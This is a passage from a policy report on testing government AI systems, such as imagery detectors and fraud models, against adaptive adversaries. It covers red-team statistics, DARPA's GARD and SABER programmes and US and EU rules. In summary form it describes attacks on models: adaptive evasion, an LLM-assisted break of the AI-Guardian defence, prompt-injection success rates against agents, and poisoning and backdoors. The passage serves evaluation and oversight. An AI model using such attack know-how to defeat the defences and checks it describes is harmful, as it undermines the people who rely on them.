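Repeated attempts matter most to a benefits office, because a fraud ring can file many claims and needs only some of them to succeed. They matter less when the adversary is an army that will hide its launchers once, on the first day of a war, and so can't make 100 attempts.

Pictures taken on the same occasion aren't independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 video frames from each of ten flights, and frames from the same flight had a correlation of 0.5, the attempts would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 15%.

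Adversarial reliability is also hard to measure because it is defined by the worst action, and the tester doesn't know which action that is. To be 95% confident that all of 20 covers succeed less than 1% of the time, an agency would need about 600 failures for each cover, or 12,000 in total. The draft requirement avoids this by having the red team choose its best cover first. The agency then has to use new pictures for the final test, since the chosen cover may have done best on the practice pictures partly by luck. The drawback is that the result depends on the red team's choice.

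### Why adaptive attackers break the calculation

The 1% bound assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. An adaptive attacker's attempts won't, so p doesn't stay fixed.

If one of 100 possible covers defeats the detector, an army that picks at random each time, without ruling out covers that failed, has a 39% chance of finding it within 50 tries and a 63% chance within 100. An army that rules out each failed cover has a 50% chance within 50 tries and is certain to find it within 100. Once an army finds the cover that works, it can use it every time. This assumes the army can tell which tries worked, which is easy with a copy of the detector and hard with a real satellite.

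An attacker can also switch to a better method. *ARMOR++* (2026) tested two attacks on a deepfake detector that had gone through adversarial training. A standard attack succeeded 6.1% of the time and the new one 19.8% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 22.9%). An agency that had run only the standard attack could have published a narrow interval around 6.1% and underestimated the attacker's success rate by a factor of three, because confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for the choice of attack. Even 19.8% may be too low, because *ARMOR++* did not adapt its attack to the defence and acknowledges that a fully adaptive test is still necessary.

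At worst, a defence fails completely. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack on a defence for image classifiers that a leading security conference had accepted. The attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% and made it give the attacker's chosen answer 92% of the time. However, the attack could make large changes to each pixel, up to a quarter of the brightness range, and the defence was chosen partly because it looked insecure. The case shows that expert reviewers can miss a complete failure, but not how often accepted defences fail.

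One way to fix the statistics is to count a whole campaign as a single attempt. Each red team gets the full budget, adapts as it likes, and either beats the system or doesn't. The formula then applies again, provided the teams are independent and as capable as the adversary. Even if five teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed is still 45%.

### Red teaming as evidence

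A red team that succeeds proves that a weakness exists, but how strongly a failed attempt suggests there is none depends on the team's skill. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a weakness the adversary could use. If the red team would find such a weakness 70% of the time, a failed attempt should lower the estimate to 23%. If the team would find it only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

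An agency can measure this skill by giving the team systems with known flaws, much as it can plant known launchers among its analysts' pictures. Google Research has published a set of deliberately weak defences it could use. *GARD*, a web page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls them "test dummies".

Test results also depend on how much effort the red team makes. In CAISI's agent test, new attacks raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. A requirement should therefore specify the red team's time, money and access as well as the pass mark. Otherwise a supplier could pass by hiring a weak team for a short test.

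### GARD and the JATIC tools

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. According to DARPA (2019), defences at the time protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance. GARD's researchers were to find defences against broad categories of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

Researchers in a DARPA programme built Armory, a testbed in which developers can test a defence against known attacks and check whether the result holds when the scenario changes (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme. The researchers also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world.

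GARD was due to end in fiscal year 2024, and the Pentagon had requested $10 million for its final year. In March 2024, Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Neither DARPA's summary nor Turek's reported remarks include success rates for a military system, so GARD is better evidence that the Pentagon can run such tests than that its models pass them.

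CDAO has its own collection of test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, one of the contractors, explains that Pentagon programmes had each been writing their own test tools, with little guarantee that these would work together. CDAO's slides *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) set out the plan for a shared set of tools and warned that "adversaries will adapt to target system weaknesses".

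HEART, one of the JATIC libraries, is a selection from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for defence uses, with a simple interface for people who write little code. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) also lists a separate toolkit that models the sensor to imitate natural problems. Testing for attacks and natural problems separately is sensible because a detector can pass one kind of test and fail the other. But a library contains only published attacks, so a red team would still have to write new ones.

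### SABER's plan for field tests

DARPA followed GARD with a programme to attack complete military systems in the field. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told potential contractors that the Pentagon had no such red teaming and that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. He manages the programme and had a reason to stress the gap. His claim about attacks also covers only operational settings. RAND had tested printed patterns outdoors, but against a detector it had set up itself rather than a system in military use.

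Bastian's diagram of a typical system marks eight places where an adversary could attack it. For example, an adversary could stage a scene before a sensor records it, enter the database to poison stored data, or query the finished model to learn about it. SABER's red team may combine physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and jamming, but the result must be an AI failure, so the programme excludes hacking that doesn't cause one.

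The plan has two exercises of nine months each, with four experiments in each one. In the first, the team tries to slow a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail its mission when the drone has no human control. Writing E for the red team's effectiveness, the programme's measure is

E = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights add up to one. E should rise 10% above its starting value by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth.

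Suppose the weights are equal and the team halves the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.3. E is then 2.5. The team could reach the final goal of 3.5 without slowing the vehicle further, by roughly halving the time and cost of the attack. That would matter because cheap attacks are more likely, but it means that E does not measure the vehicle's reliability, so an agency would want to see P on its own.

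For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the figure to divide by the normal success rate. A better attack would then raise P and lower E, so he presumably meant the success rate under attack.

The percentages are goals from March 2025, not results. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" and says the programme will assess vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. The exercises cover models that classify what sensors record, so their results will be weak evidence about a language model that summarises reports.

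### Whether anyone can list every adversary

Critics of this approach can object that a requirement covers only the adversaries its writers thought of, and that an attacker needs only one undefended route, as Cullen and colleagues point out.

A is a set of actions, though, so the definition doesn't need a complete list of adversaries. If the army in the draft requirement can do everything a militia can do to hide a launcher, a detector that meets the requirement against the army also meets it against the militia, even if officials don't know the militia exists. Officials can therefore define A by limits on money, time and access, and set those limits high enough to cover many adversaries.

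The limits can't be too generous. If A included entering the agency's network and deleting alerts, R would be close to zero for every detector and wouldn't help anyone choose between them. It makes more sense to exclude intrusion from the detector's requirement, record the exclusion, and give it to the people who look after passwords and software.

The objection is stronger against the test than against the definition, because an action can be within the army's budget even if nobody on the red team thought of it. A certificate covers such actions only within narrow sets, such as small changes to pixels. For everything else, the agency has to rely on measures that work whatever the attack, such as radar and random checks of unflagged pictures. If these reveal a new cover, the agency adds it to the test.

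So a supplier can't honestly claim that its detector is secure against all adversaries, but it can claim a value of R for a stated A. That value is meaningless unless the official relying on it also knows A.

### What the protection costs

An agency can use Raff and colleagues' inequality to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for resistance to attack. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to record such trade-offs, including effects on privacy, fairness and cost, because improving one property may make the system unacceptable in another.

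Some defences are also slow. If a detector takes a hundredth of a second per object, it can process 100,000 objects in about 17 minutes. Randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies of each object would take the same computer more than 11 days. Cullen and colleagues point out that many computers can process the copies at once, so 12 machines could keep up with each day's pictures. Methods that trace the effect of every possible small change through the network need time and memory that grow with the size of the model, and become infeasible for complex models.

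Filters for language models can block too much. *CausalArmor* (2026) tested defences for agents against attackers who could read the conversation and alter the database the agent used. Without a defence, attacks on an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 89% of the time. The PIGuard filter reduced the number of successful attacks but also blocked so much harmless material that the agent did much less of its proper work. The researchers were promoting a rival defence, but an agency can easily check whether the filter blocks too much by running a week of ordinary documents through it.

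Lowering a detector's alert threshold is the quickest way to catch more disguised launchers. Suppose this raises detection under the designed pattern from 48% to 90%, and raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The platform would then produce nearly 3,000 false alarms a day, twice the limit in the draft requirement. At two minutes a picture, the agency would need 13 analysts instead of five to check the alerts every day, including days when the army isn't hiding anything.

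## Who sets the requirements and what they demand

Officials who write requirements for a detector or a fraud model work within rules set by Congress, the White House and their own department. Only some of these rules are compulsory, though all of them appear to be.

A law binds everyone it names until the legislature changes it. A binding policy, such as a presidential memorandum or a Pentagon directive, binds government officials, and a later president or secretary can cancel it in a day. A contract term binds a supplier, because the agency can withhold payment if the supplier breaks it. Standards bodies publish technical standards, which are voluntary until a law, policy or contract requires them. An agency can ignore advice without breaking any rule.

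The Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide adapts the department's ordinary security process to AI. An instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 made the guide compulsory for AI tools that Pentagon teams use to write proprietary software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These tools must now meet the guide's requirements and have formal approval. The supplier must also guarantee by contract that it won't share the government's data and prompts or use them to train outside models. The instruction covers tools for writing code, so it doesn't make the guide compulsory for an imagery detector.

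### Civilian agencies and high-impact AI

OMB issued its two main AI memoranda on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 governs how federal agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, governs how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems, the legal category for intelligence, military and classified systems.

The strictest requirements in M-25-21 apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision, such as whether someone can access a government programme. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the minimum practices. An agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff who use it and build in fail-safes. It must also collect feedback from users and let people appeal. Agencies had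 until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

That list doesn't require agencies to test a model against someone who is trying to defeat it. An agency could include such a test before deployment, but it could also test a fraud model only on last year's claims, which wouldn't show newer methods of fraud. M-25-21 doesn't set a minimum accuracy either.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by explaining in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must track the waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. Public disclosure is the main protection against careless waivers, since the chief AI officer's job also includes promoting AI in the agency, which is a reason to want the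 system in use.

The evidence on compliance is mixed. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. NASA replied that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that its monitoring rules were unfinished and that nobody had completed an independent review. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses. It also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them. The General Services Administration's inventory doesn't sort uses by risk. These records show which forms an agency has filled in, but a completed "testing" field could mean either a thorough trial or a brief check.

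An agency can also avoid the minimum practices by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies they had been too cautious. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, OPM generally doesn't consider an AI output a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Software that screens résumés can therefore fall outside the minimum practices if the official reads the underlying record rather than relying solely on the AI's summary.

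The test is reasonable if the review happens. But in the experiments on human review, people with the evidence on screen still missed many errors, and a hiring official with 400 résumés probably won't read the ones the software ranked last. OPM's reading treats the human reviewer as a reason to drop the other safeguards, including the testing that would show how often the reviewer has to correct the model.

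M-25-22 requires agencies to use their AI contracts to keep rights over their own data, avoid dependence on one supplier, and reserve the ability to test systems after buying them. These terms mostly don't apply to solicitations issued before October 2025. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed AI purchases at five departments and agencies and found that officials had trouble defining requirements, writing contract terms, and testing early and continuously. It also found that the agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, so one office may repeat another's mistake.

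GAO has also criticised OMB's guidance. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the guidance fully addressed only two of the ten privacy challenges GAO's experts identified. The gaps included how to audit systems that process sensitive information and how to keep sensitive records separate from larger training sets, which both matter for the membership inference and inversion attacks described earlier.

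Collins also notes that in separate guidance on "unbiased" language models, OMB cautioned agencies against making suppliers disclose sensitive technical information. An agency that followed this advice might be unable to scan a model for backdoors, because weight analysis requires the model's parameters. Kegelmeyer, by contrast, advises insisting on the training data and full access to the model.

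### National security systems after June 2026

Until June 2026, the main policy for these systems was the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, or NSM-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for high-impact uses, with a procedure for waivers.

President Trump cancelled both on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the old memorandum as having burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates. Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, and 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods and a strategy for AI security. The deadline for the new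 policy allowed a gap of up to three months after the old framework ended, although agencies still had whatever internal rules they had written under it.

An outsider can't easily tell whether officials met these deadlines, because the test methods may be classified and the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. The rules may change again. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

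NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Neither definition contains a number or mentions an adversary, so an agency could call a launcher detector reliable after testing it only on launchers parked in the open. The memorandum does include adversarial attacks in its definition of AI incident response, which covers how an agency prepares for incidents and recovers from them.

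The memorandum's strongest requirement is that agencies ensure no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that forces depend on. No agency could meet this requirement literally for a detector, because a foreign army with good enough cover can degrade the detector and is not bound by any contract clause. The requirement makes more sense as a rule about suppliers, written a few months after the dispute with Anthropic. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements.

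The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. An agency head may grant an exception of up to a year to keep a supplier, and must report it in writing to two White House officials within 30 days. This is the only waiver that NSPM-11 describes in detail, and it does not concern model performance.

Commentators disagree about whether the change weakened the rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thinks NSPM-11 professes support for constitutional rights without protecting them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration as more cautious than in 2025, when it let technology companies do much as they liked. EPIC is concerned that the president removed public restrictions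 on how agencies use AI, while Klare is judging the government's increased control over the companies that build it. For an agency worried about evasion or poisoning, much depends on the test methods that were due in October.

Other policies still apply to the computers around the model and to the analysts who use it. A week after NSPM-11, Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for all such systems. The director of the NSA serves as national manager and can issue emergency directives, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. These powers can help with problems like the missing activity logs in the Army's NGC2 prototype, but they do little to stop an adversary from using camouflage netting to fool a model.

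In May 2025 the NSA published guidance on AI data security, including the security of training data, with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warned about poisoned data, weak links in the data supply chain and drift. They recommended that organisations record where data come from and use digital signatures to detect changes. Nobody checks whether an agency follows this guidance unless another rule requires it.

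Intelligence Community Directive 203, a binding policy from 2015, sets standards for written analysis. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the possibility that an adversary is deceiving them. The directive also assigns numerical ranges to probability words, so "likely" means between 55% and 80%. This is one of the few official numerical scales in the field, and analysts can easily misuse it when reporting a model's output. A confidence score of 0.69 for "launcher" falls within the range for "likely", but the score alone does not justify using the word, because it is not a measured probability that the label is correct.

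### The Pentagon's rules for weapons and other systems

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, sets the most explicit official standard on adversaries. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and they must review an approved weapon again if the expected countermeasures change substantially.

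That last rule resembles the retest condition in the draft requirement for a launcher detector. But the directive does not define "sufficient confidence". It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

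The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. A model that finds launchers in satellite images is an analytic, even if a commander uses its output to order a strike an hour later, so the standard on adaptive adversaries doesn't apply to it unless it is part of a weapon. This gap is large because the department relies on Maven in deciding what to strike.

NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by September 3, 2026. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing what the update should contain. The Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines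 but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But if AI did start to initiate strikes, it would be much harder to distinguish an analytic from a weapon.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the office that judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 so that the people buying a weapon would not be the only ones to judge it. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and evaluates whether tests accounted for adversary action. The office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, dates from December 2024 and also covers systems that aren't weapons.

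In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

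Hegseth's decision to halve the office's staff makes the standard in Directive 3000.09 harder to enforce, though it doesn't prove that a bad system has passed testing. Testing AI against adaptive adversaries is new work that needs scarce specialists, and the office took it on only two years before the cut. The military services do conduct most of the tests themselves, and a smaller office can still read their results.

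Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes speed. He called for an "AI-first" force and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the strategy also gave the chief AI office a set of "pace-setting projects". That office also issues the department's guidance on testing AI in weapons, so it has to push projects forward and help decide how much testing they need.

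Congress has required some AI security work by law, so the board can't waive it. The defence authorisation act for 2026 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems, covering threats such as model tampering and prompt injection. The act also calls for a security framework that the Pentagon can write into suppliers' contracts, and for a team to assess the models it uses. Congress left the Pentagon to decide how much protection is enough.

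### What GAO found in ten Pentagon projects

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results of an October 2026 GAO survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including ones that identify targets and process surveillance. GAO compared the projects with six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

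Most of the ten officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, which is worrying even in a small sample. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is too few to estimate a rate for the whole department.

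The memo's status was part of the problem. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that it was "not a department instruction" but something the department had signalled people should do. The division that teaches staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three of those jobs by February. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other seven.

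### Standards bodies and the European Union

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and lists security and resilience among the qualities of a trustworthy system. In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for AI. An overlay selects and adapts items from NIST's catalogue of security controls, such as access limits and logging, for one kind of system. The overlays could be more useful to federal agencies than the framework because agencies already have to apply the catalogue, and their auditors know how to check a control.

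The European standards body ETSI has published a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, based on a British code of practice. Its 13 principles run from design to the end of a system's life and cover threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A government buyer could require the standard in a contract and ask the supplier for evidence on each principle. That evidence would show that the supplier had considered poisoning, for example, but not how many launchers a poisoned model would miss.

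Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, and it names the attacks more clearly than any of the American documents. Once its duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify what that level must be, and developers need not declare accuracy under attack.

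The act excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army's launcher detector is therefore exempt, whoever built it. If a civil protection agency used the same detector to find vehicles after a flood, the exemption would not cover that use.

The table compares the main documents. None of them sets a minimum level of performance under attack.

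| Document | Kind | Whom it binds | What it requires about adversaries | Who checks | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Binding policy | Civilian federal agencies | No specific test | The agency, OMB and GAO | The agency's chief AI officer, publicly |
| NSPM-11 | Binding policy | Military, intelligence and other national security agencies | No company or adversary may be able to disable or degrade a system | The agencies, with reports to the White House | Agency heads, for supplier contracts, for up to a year |
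| Directive 203 | Binding policy | Intelligence analysts | Describe possible deception in sources | Each agency reviews its own reports | The director of national intelligence can amend it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy | The Pentagon, for weapons only | Test against adaptive adversaries | Senior officials and the operational test office | The deputy secretary, for the senior review |
| 2026 defence authorisation act | Law | The Pentagon | Write a policy on AI security threats | Congress | Only Congress, unless the act allows exceptions |
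| Article 15, EU AI Act | Law | Developers of high-risk systems | Measures against poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks | Mostly the developer, then national authorities | National authorities can delay the developer's assessment in exceptional cases |
| NSA, NIST and ETSI documents | Advice and standards | Nobody, unless another rule adopts them | Practices against poisoning and other attacks | Whoever adopts them | Not needed |

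### A fraud model and an imagery model

M-25-21 binds federal agencies, so it would cover a federal benefits office that uses a model to choose which claims to investigate. A state unemployment office follows its own state's rules.

The office first decides whether the model is high-impact. Its scores affect access to a government programme, which suggests that it is. But the office could follow OPM's reasoning and argue that an investigator independently reviews every claim before refusing it, so the score isn't a principal basis for any refusal. If the office accepts that argument, it can skip the minimum practices.

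If the office does treat the model as high-impact, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires it to report the model individually in the public inventory. The office must also test the model, assess its impact and give claimants a way to appeal. The impact assessment covers matters such as privacy, according to ML Strategies, a consultancy. These practices protect an honest claimant from the model much better than they protect the office from a fraud ring. Appeals would reveal claims that the office wrongly stopped but almost none of the fraud that the model missed, because fraudsters who get paid have no reason to appeal.

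M-25-21 doesn't apply to a classified imagery model at NGA, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that the public inventory omits the intelligence agencies. NGA must instead follow NSPM-11, the committee's cybersecurity baselines and any classified policy. Analysts who write reports from the model's detections must also meet Directive 203. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply because the model isn't a weapon.

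Foreign soldiers can't appeal against a detection, and nobody outside the government can look up whether the agency waived a test. The intelligence committees in Congress and the agency's inspector general can examine the model, but they also oversee many other programmes. The agency's one advantage over the benefits office is that its staff think about deception all the time and Directive 203 requires them to write about it.

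The benefits office works under detailed public rules that barely mention adversaries. The rules for NGA, the imagery agency, assume there are adversaries, but outsiders mostly can't check those rules. The benefits office could borrow from NGA by including a planted set of false claims in its pre-deployment testing. NGA, in turn, could keep a classified register of waivers for its inspector general, modelled on the public one in M-25-21.

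### Fixed thresholds or the official's judgement

A government could replace words like "appropriate" and "sufficient" with a number. It might require every detector to find 90% of objects while a red team with a stated budget tries to hide them.

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it is hard to relax once the result is known. An official who has spent $10 million on a detector and promised it to commanders by spring will be tempted to call 84% sufficient. If the rule requires 90%, the official has to ask for a waiver. A fixed threshold also saves work, because forty-six staff at the test office can compare a result with a pass mark far more quickly than they can decide whether each programme's confidence was justified. GAO's audit found that, without a threshold, six officials who had identified risks in their projects could not tell from the principles whether a risk was too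 large.

The case for judgement is that a single threshold suits few systems. A map of flooded roads doesn't need the same resistance to deception as a target list. A threshold can even make things worse. Suppose a detector finds 88% of covered launchers and the threshold is 90%. Banning the detector would leave most launchers unfound, because analysts searching by hand could check only a small share of the objects. Suppliers may also train their models to pass the official test, and a threshold that specifies today's red-team budget will be out of date when attacks get cheaper.

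American policy now leaves more to agencies' judgement. FAS, a science policy group, describes M-25-21 as more flexible and more agency-driven than the Biden administration's guidance. It had earlier found that overlapping rules were difficult for agencies and suppliers to navigate. Adding rules doesn't necessarily improve safety if officials can't work out which ones apply.

It would probably be better to require a pass mark for every system without setting the same one for all. The official responsible for a system would choose and record the pass mark and the adversary before testing, and someone not responsible for the delivery date would have to approve any later change. The 88% detector could then go into service under a one-year waiver that specifies the shortfall and the radar coverage meant to compensate for it. The official who knows the system would still set the standard, but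 couldn't lower it to 84% alone after a disappointing test.

A government could still set a common threshold where many offices do the same task and data are plentiful. This would suit benefits fraud, since several offices could test their models on the same planted claims every month. It would not suit launcher detection, because the covers, sensors and consequences differ between missions. Most of this requires no new law. OMB could add the recorded pass mark to its minimum practices, and the Pentagon could extend the standard on adaptive adversaries to analytics that feed its target lists.
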